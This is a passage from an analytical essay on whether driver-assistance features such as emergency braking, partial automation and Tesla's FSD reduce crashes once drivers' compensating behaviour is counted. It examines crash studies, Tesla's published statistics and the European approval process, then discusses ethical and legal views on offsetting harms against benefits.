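If drivers had not changed their behavior, the benefit would have been 50%. The per-car comparison includes the effects of everything drivers did in response, while the per-mile comparison leaves out the crashes that came from extra driving. Using rear impacts as a stand-in for exposure also hides part of the effect of careless driving, because abrupt stops caused more rear impacts.

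### Emergency braking

The largest studies of emergency braking come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs the partnership and does the analysis. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police reports from 16 states. It used rear impacts as the stand-in for exposure, a method called *quasi-induced exposure*:

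effectiveness = 1 − (*A* ÷ *B*) ÷ (*C* ÷ *D*)

Here *A* is the number of times vehicles with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead, and *B* is the number of times another vehicle hit them from behind. *C* and *D* are the same numbers for vehicles without emergency braking. After adjusting for drivers' ages, the weather, the type of vehicle and other factors, PARTS found that emergency braking prevented 49% of crashes into the vehicle ahead. It prevented 55% of those with a moderate or worse injury and 42% of those with a serious or fatal one. Emergency braking has also become more effective, preventing 45.5% of crashes into the vehicle ahead for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for 2021 to 2023.

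This method can detect some compensation. If a driver looks at his phone and hits the car ahead, *A* rises and *B* does not, so the measured benefit falls. But the method cancels out the effect of extra driving. It would also hide some of the harm if drivers with emergency braking stopped more abruptly, which is a reasonable worry given what Evans and Gerrish found for antilock brakes.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the stand-in against mileage readings for 8.6 million vehicles. Emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 50% per mile (95% confidence interval 47% to 53%). The stand-in gave 48% for the same vehicles, so if anything it slightly underestimates the benefit. Vehicles with emergency braking were also hit from behind 6% less often per mile, although an analysis that treated each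 vehicle separately could not rule out that the rate was unchanged. There was no sign of the abrupt stopping that the stand-in would have hidden.

The 50% reduction already includes the effect of any inattention that emergency braking induced. If drivers looked at their phones more because the car would brake, the resulting crashes that it failed to prevent are in the count. This inattention may have made the benefit smaller, but it did not come close to canceling it. PARTS did not measure how many crashes the braking would have prevented if drivers had not changed their behavior, so the size of the offset is unknown. PARTS also could not match mileage to drivers' age or sex, so some of the 50% could reflect differences between the people who bought vehicles with and without the braking.

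Insurance claims per year of coverage also reflect the effect of any extra driving. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, calculated this rate in two 2021 studies that Cicchino describes. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings, and 13% lower for BMWs. These reductions are much smaller than 50%, mainly because the claims include many accidents that emergency braking does not address, such as bumps in parking lots. Axios reports newer results from the institute that show a 13% reduction for emergency braking alone and up to 39% for a bundle that also includes adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention and automatic braking in reverse.

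PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined where emergency braking may work less well. Among drivers aged 75 and over, 31.5% of vehicles that rear-ended another had emergency braking, compared with 44.5% of vehicles that were rear-ended. Among drivers under 25, the gap was larger, at 17.8% and 34.3%. The braking therefore seems to help young drivers more, which we would not expect if having it led them to take more risks. PARTS also found that vehicles with emergency braking made up an unexpectedly large share of crashes on curves and on icy or snowy roads. Poor grip and the limits of sensors could explain this without any change in driving. The study cannot establish causes, and because it includes only vehicles that crashed, it cannot show whether the braking led people to drive more or less carefully overall.

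### Partial automation

Cicchino compared crashes per mile for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, using police reports from 17 states. The main comparison covered highways without intersections, where people use partial automation most. Rogues with emergency braking alone hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as Rogues without it. Rogues that also had partial automation hit the vehicle ahead 26% less often than those with emergency braking alone. They also had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane departure prevention, which briefly steers a drifting car back. Both differences were borderline statistically significant, and readers could easily have taken them as evidence that partial automation was preventing crashes.

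Cicchino made the same comparisons on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers rarely use the system and it can steer only when following another vehicle. The reductions were larger, at 43% and 31%. Partial automation is unlikely to explain a benefit that was greatest where people hardly used it. Better headlights may explain part of it, since the difference in lane-departure crashes on highways was larger after dark than in daylight. The people who paid extra for the system may also have had different driving habits. Among the BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

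Cicchino compared crash rates over all the miles each car drove, so the results include any crashes caused by drivers trusting the system too much. But the data showed only whether a car had partial automation, and many owners rarely turn it on. Reagan and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, found that drivers used Volvo's version for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the model of the system. LeBlanc and colleagues found that 28% of cars with Super Cruise never used it.

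Low use makes a large effect hard to detect. Suppose that the BMW drivers used partial automation on 20% of their highway miles, that all their highway miles would have been equally dangerous without it, and that they drove normally when it was off. If the system prevented every lane-departure crash while it was on, the overall rate of these crashes would fall by only 20%. If it raised the crash rate on those miles by 85%, the overall rate would rise by 17%. The confidence interval includes both results, so under these assumptions the BMW data cannot distinguish between the two cases.

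Other studies have the same difficulty. The Highway Loss Data Institute found no further drop in claims when Nissans or BMWs had partial automation in addition to adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. These findings are reasons to doubt that partial automation has had a large benefit across all the cars that have it, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens while partial automation is on.

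PARTS also found that vehicles with lane departure warnings and brief corrective steering had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes than vehicles with neither. Vehicles that also had lane centering, which steers continuously, had 4.4% fewer. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the study shows no extra benefit from lane centering across crashes of all severities. For serious and fatal crashes, only vehicles with lane centering had a statistically significant reduction, of 12% (confidence interval 1% to 21%).

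Rear impacts are a less suitable stand-in for exposure here because cars run off the road more often in rural areas, while rear impacts are more common elsewhere. A driver who dozes because the car steers itself may leave the road without becoming more likely to be hit from behind, so the method could detect that harm. But the method would still cancel out the effect of extra driving if rear impacts rose in proportion.

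The nine manufacturers in this study did not include Tesla. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* page now lists Tesla as a participant, but the published estimates for lane centering do not cover FSD.

### Every registered car in Texas

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) combined records of all cars registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. Two of them had earlier concluded that drivers trade the added safety of airbags for faster trips. In the new paper, they studied a package of features that included emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warnings and blind-spot protection.

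They compared versions of the same model that gained these features at different times. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for example, gained them in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version did not have them during the study. This comparison removes lasting differences between buyers of expensive and basic versions, so it measures the effect of the features as long as their arrival did not change who bought the more expensive versions.

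Cars with the features had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents, 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles, and about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. The estimated difference in fatal accidents involving other vehicles was close to zero, with a range from 22% fewer to 28% more. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that a lane departure warning might wake a drowsy driver who is alone on the road. That would be a rescue from a risk that already existed, unless the driver let himself get drowsy because he had the warning.

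The Texas study is well suited to capturing how drivers compensate for driver-assistance features. Maheshri and colleagues chose not to divide accidents by miles, because the features might change how much people drive. Their results therefore include the effects of any extra trips and careless driving, which they treat as part of what they want to measure. When they examined mileage separately, they found no significant change, although the data are also consistent with an increase of about 12%.

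If the Texas estimates of 11% and 14% reductions are right, compensation did not cancel the benefit. But they may include effects of something besides driver assistance. In the PARTS injury study, crashes into the vehicle ahead made up about 8% of the total, so halving them would prevent only about 4% of all crashes. The lane features in that study prevented about 5% of single-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle left the road. The Texas reductions are much larger, even though they include compensation that the PARTS method can hide. The comparison is rough because the crash categories differ and the Texas package had more features, but large compensation should still have lowered the Texas figures.

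One possible explanation is that cars gained other improvements in the same model year, such as better headlights. Maheshri and colleagues checked whether the features attracted different buyers. Most owner characteristics differed by less than 5%, and people who bought the features early had crashed about as often before buying as people who bought them later. These checks would not detect the effect of better headlights. Maheshri and colleagues also found that the effect on accidents did not vary clearly with weather, road type or time of day, which they take as a sign that the results do not depend on drivers' attitudes to risk. However, PARTS found that emergency braking works less well in the dark and in bad weather, so a benefit that is equally large in all conditions could come partly from something else.

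Estimates for the worst crashes agree somewhat better. Using national data from 2016 to 2022, NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in fatal crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The confidence interval, 2% to 42%, includes the Texas estimate of about a third. But it also includes reductions of only a few percent, so it doesn't strongly support the Texas estimate.

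The Texas benefit was also larger in later model years than in the first year with the features. If drivers came to rely on the features and took more risks over time, we might expect the benefit to shrink. But this comparison doesn't rule out growing complacency, because it involves different cars and owners, and improvements in the technology could hide the effect. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have made such improvements or that drivers may have learned to use the features better.

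### Emergency systems and systems that take over the task

Emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes it is designed to prevent, and the result is similar whether researchers measure exposure by mileage or by rear impacts. This fits Hedlund's conditions, which predict that drivers will compensate little for emergency braking and more for partial automation. Drivers seem to pay less attention when they use partial automation, but crash studies have found neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. There is strong evidence that emergency braking helps, but no comparably strong evidence that partial automation adds enough risk to cancel its benefits.

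The effects of partial automation and emergency braking are hard to separate because cars with partial automation usually have both. When a driver looks away because the car is steering, the emergency brake may prevent a resulting crash. If partial automation doesn't change the crash rate, it may do very little, or it may prevent some crashes and cause about as many others. A study that counts only crashes could not tell which.

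The Texas study does not separate them either, because its package combines emergency braking with adaptive cruise control, which takes over part of the driving and was associated with more speeding in Boston. The accident data end in 2018, and the Nissan and BMW systems that Cicchino studied were early designs that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer systems that allow hands-free driving or work on more roads may prevent more crashes, but they also give drivers more chances to stop paying attention.

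PARTS recommends measuring the miles that people drive with each feature both available and switched on. Researchers could then look for effects among owners who use partial automation a lot, where they should be easier to detect. They would still need to compare these owners with similar drivers who lack the system, and to count each car's crashes with the system both on and off. Counting only crashes with the system on would miss those that happen because drivers get used to looking at their phones while the car steers, then do the same when they are steering themselves.

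## What Tesla's published crash statistics can show

The independent studies do not cover FSD, so estimates of its crash rate have to start with Tesla's own figures. The fullest set is an online dashboard that Tesla shared with European regulators in April 2026. Reuters reported that Tesla later made the dashboard public and called it a key piece of the evidence behind the Dutch approval.

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard is named after the European rule under which the company is seeking exemptions. Its main crash figures cover North America from January to October 2025. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. It compares FSD with two groups of manually driven Teslas. One group has active safety features such as emergency braking and lane departure correction, and the other consists mainly of early cars that lack them.

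| Major collisions per million miles | FSD | Manual, with active safety | Manual, without | FSD against "with" | FSD against "without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.643 | 45% lower | 82% lower |
| Main roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 1.390 | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Busier town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.483 | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 2.058 | 40% lower | 71% lower |

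The estimate of how many collisions FSD prevented depends heavily on the baseline. Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles. Over the same miles on the same types of road, manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have had about 750 at their usual rates, and the early manually driven cars about 1,850. Tesla could therefore say that FSD avoided about 370 major collisions, or about 1,470. FSD cannot have prevented the extra 1,100, because they come from the difference between two groups of manually driven cars. For cars that already have emergency braking, the smaller number is the relevant one, a reduction of 49%.

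### Who drove, and where

Tesla acknowledges some limits of these comparisons. It could separate miles by type of road, but not by traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and it says these factors may influence when people turn on FSD. It therefore presents the results as associations, not as estimates of what FSD caused.

Road type shows how much such differences can matter. Highways, where crashes are rarest, made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of miles driven manually with active safety features. An analyst who pooled all the miles would find 61% fewer major collisions with FSD, instead of the 49% found when accounting for road type. Even on the same highway, driving is safer at noon than on a wet night. Adjusting for such conditions could shrink the gap further, or widen it if people tend to use FSD when they are tired.

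The cars and their owners may differ too. Tesla limits the FSD figures to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer and cameras, but the manual group appears to include older cars and people who never bought FSD. In Cicchino's study of Nissans, such differences probably explained a 43% gap on slow roads, where drivers rarely used partial automation. Differences between cars and buyers could therefore explain much of the gap of about half in Tesla's figures.

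Tesla used a better-matched group in its study of lane changes, where all the cars had Hardware 4 and owners who had enabled FSD. It recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, compared with 528 in 106 million manual ones. The software probably doesn't account for all of that 99% lower rate, because a driver who sees a difficult merge coming can take over, which makes it a manual lane change.

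### Emergency braking and tired drivers

According to Tesla's summary, emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than in manual driving, although its detailed table puts the low end at 73%. Tesla treats this as a sign of safety because each activation means a crash was likely. A company that scored itself by the number of rescues would rate FSD worse than manual driving, because the brakes activated 35 times per million miles with FSD and 187 times in manual driving.

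The totals also show that a count of activations is a poor measure of crashes prevented. In ten months, emergency braking activated about 4.7 million times in manually driven Teslas in North America. If those cars had crashed as often as the early Teslas without active safety features, they would have had about 16,000 more major collisions. That is one for every 290 activations, and some of the difference is probably due to other improvements in newer cars. The great majority of activations therefore cannot have prevented a major collision, though the braking also prevented milder ones.

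Emergency braking may activate less often with FSD partly because FSD does the braking itself. If the car slows smoothly for stopped traffic while the man is asleep on the highway, the emergency brake never activates, and this measure doesn't record his ten minutes of sleep.

On highways, Tesla's driver monitoring detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. The lower rate with FSD counts against the view that it makes many people drowsy. But Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns", and if the detector relies partly on how a person steers, it will find less fatigue when the software is steering. The sample is also small, with 1.6 million FSD miles out of 1.2 billion on highways.

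The European evidence on crashes is much more limited. Tesla's engineering drivers, who are trained professionals, covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries, and the company reports no collisions due to the system's performance. At the North American rates for manual driving with active safety features, even ordinary drivers without that training would be expected to have fewer than two collisions over that distance, major and minor combined, and would have about a one-in-five chance of having none.

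Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the European study for a report published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They agreed that the study covered too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as honking, turn signals and hard braking, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of danger. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

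### From ten times safer to twice as safe

Tesla's executives have made much larger claims in public, including that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* describes a Reuters investigation of these claims, published in May 2026. Tesla had compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags fired with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

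The federal data also list airbag crashes separately. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan counted only airbag crashes for both Teslas and the American fleet, Tesla's advantage fell from about tenfold to about threefold. Even this comparison sets Teslas averaging 4.1 years old against a fleet averaging 12.8. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted called Tesla's statistics misleading marketing.

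Tesla says it used the tow-away data because they came closest to its own definition of a major collision among the federal sources it considered. It acknowledges that the comparison involves unavoidable assumptions and notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the national average look too safe. Tesla considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct. That comparison is better, but it supports a much smaller claim, that cars using FSD go about twice as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety features, according to the dashboard's figures.

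Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar correction before the dashboard existed, in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025). In the figures he examined, Teslas using FSD drove 8.9 million miles between major collisions, which was 5.9 times the distance for the average American car but only 1.8 times the distance for a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

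Koopman listed many other faults. Tesla gave no figures for deaths, did not account for differences between drivers, and did not clearly define "highway." FSD probably drives easier miles, since it reportedly shuts off in sun glare. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Tesla also redacts the crash details it gives NHTSA, so outsiders cannot check its analysis.

Some of these faults matter less when both groups are Teslas. Destroyed equipment would hide manual crashes as well as FSD crashes, so it would distort the comparison only if it hid a larger share of one kind. The dashboard also divides roads into four types instead of two. But the problems with drivers and easy miles remain. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, and that Tesla's report didn't help determine which. That was a reasonable conclusion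 about the 2025 report. The dashboard provides somewhat better evidence of a benefit, although nobody can say how much of the 49% would remain after a proper adjustment.

Tesla has also used its crash rates to estimate lives saved. According to Electrek, it told European regulators that FSD could have saved 32,000. Researchers said this assumed that FSD-equipped Teslas replaced every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles. The figure is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical fleet and does not count people FSD has saved.

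### What a perfect crash rate would miss

Even if Tesla solved all these problems and published exact crash rates per mile for the same drivers in the same conditions with FSD on and off, the comparison would still leave out some of the harm that FSD can induce.

The figure of 370 major collisions avoided assumes that drivers would have covered all 1.9 billion miles without FSD, so it doesn't account for trips people take only because they have it. If drivers would have skipped a tenth of the miles, the figure falls to about 295, because they could not have crashed on trips they didn't take. If they would have skipped about half, it falls to about zero.

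Tesla's comparison would also leave out the harm from habits that drivers carry over from FSD to manual driving, and that harm would even make FSD look better. Suppose that people who use FSD had 2,500 of the 12,668 major collisions in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but would have had only 2,200 if FSD had not accustomed them to looking away. The extra 300 collisions would offset most of the 370 that FSD prevented. Tesla would record those 300 as manual collisions, which would raise the rate that it compares with FSD. Only a count of all crashes per car, with FSD on or off, would include both effects.

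Crashes just after a driver takes over are also hard to attribute. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This is better than counting only crashes with FSD on at impact, since drivers often take over when they see trouble. But NHTSA's crash-reporting rule uses 30 seconds, and Koopman notes that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger.

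Tesla counts a crash that falls outside the five seconds as a manual collision. If 100 of the 12,668 manual collisions happened soon enough after FSD switched off to be attributed to it, the reduction would fall from 49% to about 35%. About 350 such collisions would erase the reduction. That many seems unlikely, because it would nearly double the number of FSD collisions, but Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the figures for both windows. Outsiders cannot calculate them because, as Senator Markey's office pointed out to NHTSA, the agency's crash-reporting rule does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive.

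### The crash in Katy, Texas

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 going more than 70 miles per hour on a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a brick house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the software, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

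Under Tesla's rule, this crash could go in either column, depending on whether FSD was on within five seconds of the impact, but neither column would show whether FSD induced the risk. If the driver would have floored the accelerator in any car, the risk was pre-existing, even if FSD was on a second before the impact. But if he was supervising FSD with his feet away from the pedals and pressed the wrong one when he tried to take over, FSD helped to induce the risk, even if it had been off for ten seconds. The finding that he overrode the software is important for assigning blame, but an evaluator also needs to know why he pressed the pedal.

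Tesla's Pedal Misapplication Mitigation intervenes when a driver presses the wrong pedal. It is one of the active safety features in the manual baseline, so the crashes it prevents in manual driving count against FSD in Tesla's comparison, as they should. Drivers pressed the wrong pedal long before cars could intervene, and the mistake doesn't come from expecting the car to catch it. These interventions are therefore among the clearest examples of rescue from pre-existing risk, and a company has a good case for counting them, though it would have to subtract false alarms and cases in which the driver would have corrected the mistake in time.

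The dashboard also includes videos of FSD avoiding collisions at the last second, and these are harder to classify. If another driver runs a red light and FSD brakes, the danger came from outside the car, but an alert driver might have braked too. If the Tesla's driver had stopped watching the road because FSD was on, he needed rescuing partly because of FSD.

### The decision in Europe

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in April 2026, and eleven other EU countries had recognized that approval by early December. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. The vote has been postponed several times, and the responsible committee could now hold it on December 15 (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months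 (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026).

Tesla has made concessions, including renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, cutting the amount by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and adding earlier attention warnings. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The European Commission has said the parties still consider further technical changes necessary. These changes may well make the system safer, but they also mean the North American crash rates come from a different version than the one Europeans would use.

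Germany supports EU approval, and its transport minister said he wanted drivers across the EU to benefit as soon as possible, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that France has refused to approve the system in its earlier form, partly because of speeding, and that Norway's road agency has told drivers that Tesla's statistics make the cars look safer than the data under review do.

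RDW tested the system for more than a year and a half on a track and on public roads. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it also independently validated the process Tesla used to collect its data. Tesla reports a joint audit, lasting several months, that checked whether it had assigned collisions to the right category. These checks make errors in the counts less likely, but they cannot show what the same drivers would have done without FSD.

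The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a watchdog group, wants a stricter comparison. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that there is no evidence of benefits beyond those of emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which new European cars must have anyway. The dashboard offers some evidence of such a benefit, but Tesla produced it and it has the weaknesses described above. ETSC also asks for independent proof that the system does not introduce new risks. RDW maintains that the system contributes to road safety when used correctly. That may be true, but much of the induced risk comes from drivers who use it incorrectly, by sleeping or texting.

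Tesla has requested an exemption that would let FSD start a lane change even when the car has detected that the driver is not paying attention. In support, it reports that only 2.5% of FSD lane changes in North America, or 13 million over two months, came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. Tesla should be able to calculate how often those 13 million ended in a collision, but the safety figures it presents combine attentive and inattentive drivers.

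## Whether benefits can cancel harms in ethics and in law

Even if regulators knew exactly how many crashes FSD prevents and how many it adds, they might disagree about approving it, because a system can reduce total crashes and leave some people in more danger than before.

The usual argument for approving the system is that it reduces the total number of people who get hurt and each person's harm counts equally, so the system is justified. Crash studies can show whether a system reduces the total. But even if it does, the conclusion follows only if a lower total is enough to justify a system, no matter who gets hurt or how.

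In the version of the million-trip example where risky trips double, the full system prevents 70 crashes and adds 29. The total falls by 41, which is enough to support the usual argument.

### A positive balance of risks

A well-known version of this standard comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its second rule says that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. The Commission called this "a positive balance of risks".

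The word "unless" makes a positive balance necessary for a license, but not sufficient. The key findings published by iMOVE go further, calling automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The closest rule in the report says only that introducing such systems may be ethically required if they can reduce harm.

The Commission also wanted designers to prevent critical situations from arising. A car that lulls its driver to sleep and then brakes for him does badly by that standard, however good its brakes are. The Commission was writing mainly about cars that need no supervision, but the standard seems at least as reasonable for cars that need it.

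The best-known case for accepting a modest net benefit is RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They modeled 500 scenarios to compare allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Part of the gain comes from cars improving faster once they are on the road.

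This is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but it is hard to apply to FSD. Kalra and Groves started from cars that were already 10% safer, whereas regulators do not know whether FSD makes people safer once they include its effects on drivers. A regulator can also decide more than when to approve a system. For example, it could require the company to monitor drivers more strictly as a condition of early approval. Even if the full system is a net improvement over no assistance, that is no reason to prefer it to emergency braking alone, which does better in the example.

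### When different people gain and lose

The net reduction of 41 crashes does not show who is hurt. Suppose 60 of the 70 prevented crashes would have hurt people in the car and 10 a pedestrian, while 14 of the 29 added crashes hurt people in the car and 15 a pedestrian. Then 46 fewer crashes hurt people in these cars, but 5 more hurt pedestrians, much as Peltzman thought had happened after the safety rules of the 1960s. The drivers chose the system and enjoy its convenience, while the pedestrians had no say in it.

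The Ethics Commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and it bars people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. It allows a car's programming to minimize the number of victims in an unavoidable crash, but only if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The Commission was discussing emergencies rather than licensing, but the same reasoning would count against the system in the example, because pedestrians could object to it before knowing which of them it would hurt.

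A consequentialist, who judges a policy only by its results, would reply that people in cars matter just as much as pedestrians. Refusing the system would spare the pedestrians but let a larger number of drivers and passengers get hurt, and they could object too. Many people also walk on some days and drive on others, so they might be safer overall with the system. This reply works well against the view that no group should ever face a higher risk, since that view would rule out almost any change to the roads, but it is unconvincing for someone who never rides in such a car and only bears the added risk. If stricter monitoring could protect the pedestrians without losing the other benefits, a consequentialist should want it as well.

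Harm to a driver who believed that his car would always stop can't be discounted on the grounds that he accepted the risk, because he didn't knowingly accept the risk that it wouldn't. The Commission defends people's freedom to make unreasonable choices and maintains that they must be able to decide for themselves whether to drive when tired. But that freedom doesn't entitle a driver to FSD, and a company that withholds it from him when he is drowsy has not stopped him from driving.

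Koopman, who criticized Tesla's crash statistics, has also argued that a positive balance of benefits over harms is not enough to show that a system is safe. The average can improve while risk shifts onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. Relying on the average can also excuse driving that would count as negligent if a person did it. And deaths are so rare that nobody can measure the balance when a system first goes on the road.

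A consequentialist can accept the points about measurement and negligence and still weigh total benefits against total harms. A driver with a clean thirty-year record still gets a ticket for running a stop sign, and the consequentialist can explain that penalties make people more careful. That explanation also supports penalties for companies, which can often correct a fault in thousands of cars at once.

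### Causing harm and preventing it

Another objection is that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. Seana Shiffrin defended a version of this view in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save him from a greater injury. But nobody may break his arm without his consent to give him an advantage such as a better memory, even if he would gain more than he lost. Shiffrin calls such an advantage a *pure benefit*, because it neither removes nor prevents a harm. In one of her examples, a rich man drops gold from a plane as a gift to the people on an island, and one piece breaks someone's arm. The injured man ends up better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he can still have a complaint against the donor.

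Avoiding a crash prevents a harm, so on Shiffrin's view it can justify a lesser injury to the person it protects. If the car has to brake hard enough to break a passenger's wrist to save his life, it should brake. But in the example, the people hurt in the 29 added crashes are not the people the system saved, and it is much harder to justify breaking one man's arm to rescue another. A chance to rest or answer messages is a pure benefit, which makes it a weak reason for endangering a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

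The consequentialist can reply that every country accepts some injuries for the sake of convenience. Governments could save many lives by cutting every speed limit in half, and none does. Anyone who thinks that is reasonable can't object to driver assistance merely because it trades some injuries for convenience. However, nearly everyone benefits from fast roads, including people who don't drive, while the convenience of partial automation goes mostly to the people who have it.

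A company might also argue that it doesn't cause the added crashes, because it only supplied the steering and the driver chose to look away. Many people think enabling a harm is less serious than inflicting it. This may be a good reason to blame the driver more than the company, but the pedestrian's injuries are the same whoever is to blame.

### Making up for a risk

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity asked in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) whether someone who imposes an excessive risk can make their conduct permissible by also reducing risk by the same amount. They concluded that this defense works only in some cases, which matters for people who buy carbon offsets to make up for their emissions.

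Whether a benefit can cancel a harm often depends on whose risk goes down. If a man speeds past one school every morning and pays for a crossing guard at another, the total danger to children may be no greater than before, but the children at the first school are still in danger.

Driver assistance can offset risk in both ways. When the emergency brake saves a driver who fell asleep because the car was steering itself, it reduces a risk that the system created, for the same people at the same moment. The offset is only partial, since the brake does not make a sleeping driver as safe as an alert one. When the brake saves a drowsy driver who would have driven in any car, it reduces a risk that the system did not create, as the crossing guard does.

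If no more children get hurt in total, a consequentialist may see nothing wrong with the man driving fast and paying for the guard, compared with doing neither. But the man could pay for the guard and also slow down, just as a company could keep its emergency braking and limit its steering. So even someone who cares only about totals should not accept a harm that the company could easily avoid while still providing the benefit.

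### What courts count

Courts usually decide what a particular defendant owes a particular victim, so they don't subtract the lives that the defendant saved elsewhere. Section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, is a standard American statement of the rule. If wrongful conduct harms someone and also benefits the same interest of the same person, the court can reduce the damages to the extent that this is fair. For example, a surgeon who operates without permission may owe less for the pain he caused if he also spared the patient future pain, but not because he has cured other patients.

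A court would have to choose a baseline before applying this rule. If the drowsy man on the highway sued Tesla over a wrist broken during hard braking, the company could seek a deduction for the crash it prevented, but not if the court compared his night with one in which he pulled over.

American law also treats people differently if they created the danger. A passerby generally has no duty to rescue a stranger. But under section 321 of the *Restatement*, people who realize, or should realize, that they have created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. If a man knocks someone off a pier and then throws him a rope, he has only done his duty. Similarly, if a company should know that its steering puts drivers to sleep, saving them with the emergency brake is more like fulfilling a duty than being generous. The Ethics Commission also expects manufacturers to keep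 monitoring the systems they have sold and to improve them where possible and reasonable.

Ariel Porat argued in *Offsetting Risks* (2007) that courts should count the risks a defendant reduced as well as those the defendant created. Otherwise, a defendant whose negligent choice raised one risk and lowered another can pay for more harm than the choice added overall. This can lead people to avoid choices that do more good than harm. For example, a doctor might pass over the best treatment because he would pay for its side effects and get no credit for the illness it prevents.

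His proposal would make a large difference in the version of the example where risky trips rise to 40,000. The system then prevents 70 crashes and adds 87, for a net increase of 17. A company that had to pay for all 87 would pay for about five times the net harm. If courts deducted the 70 prevented crashes, it would pay roughly 20% of the damages for each added crash. But if the company should have sold emergency braking alone, which would have prevented the same 70 crashes, courts would have nothing to deduct, because the full system did not reduce risk compared with that alternative.

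A pedestrian who received only 20% of her medical costs could fairly ask why she should pay for the safety of strangers. Companies also already get some reward for safety, because buyers will pay more for a car that protects them. Buyers are less likely to pay to protect pedestrians, so a deduction from damages makes the most economic sense when the system has made people outside the car safer. A government could instead reward that benefit directly, and injured people would still receive full compensation.

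### *Benavides v. Tesla*

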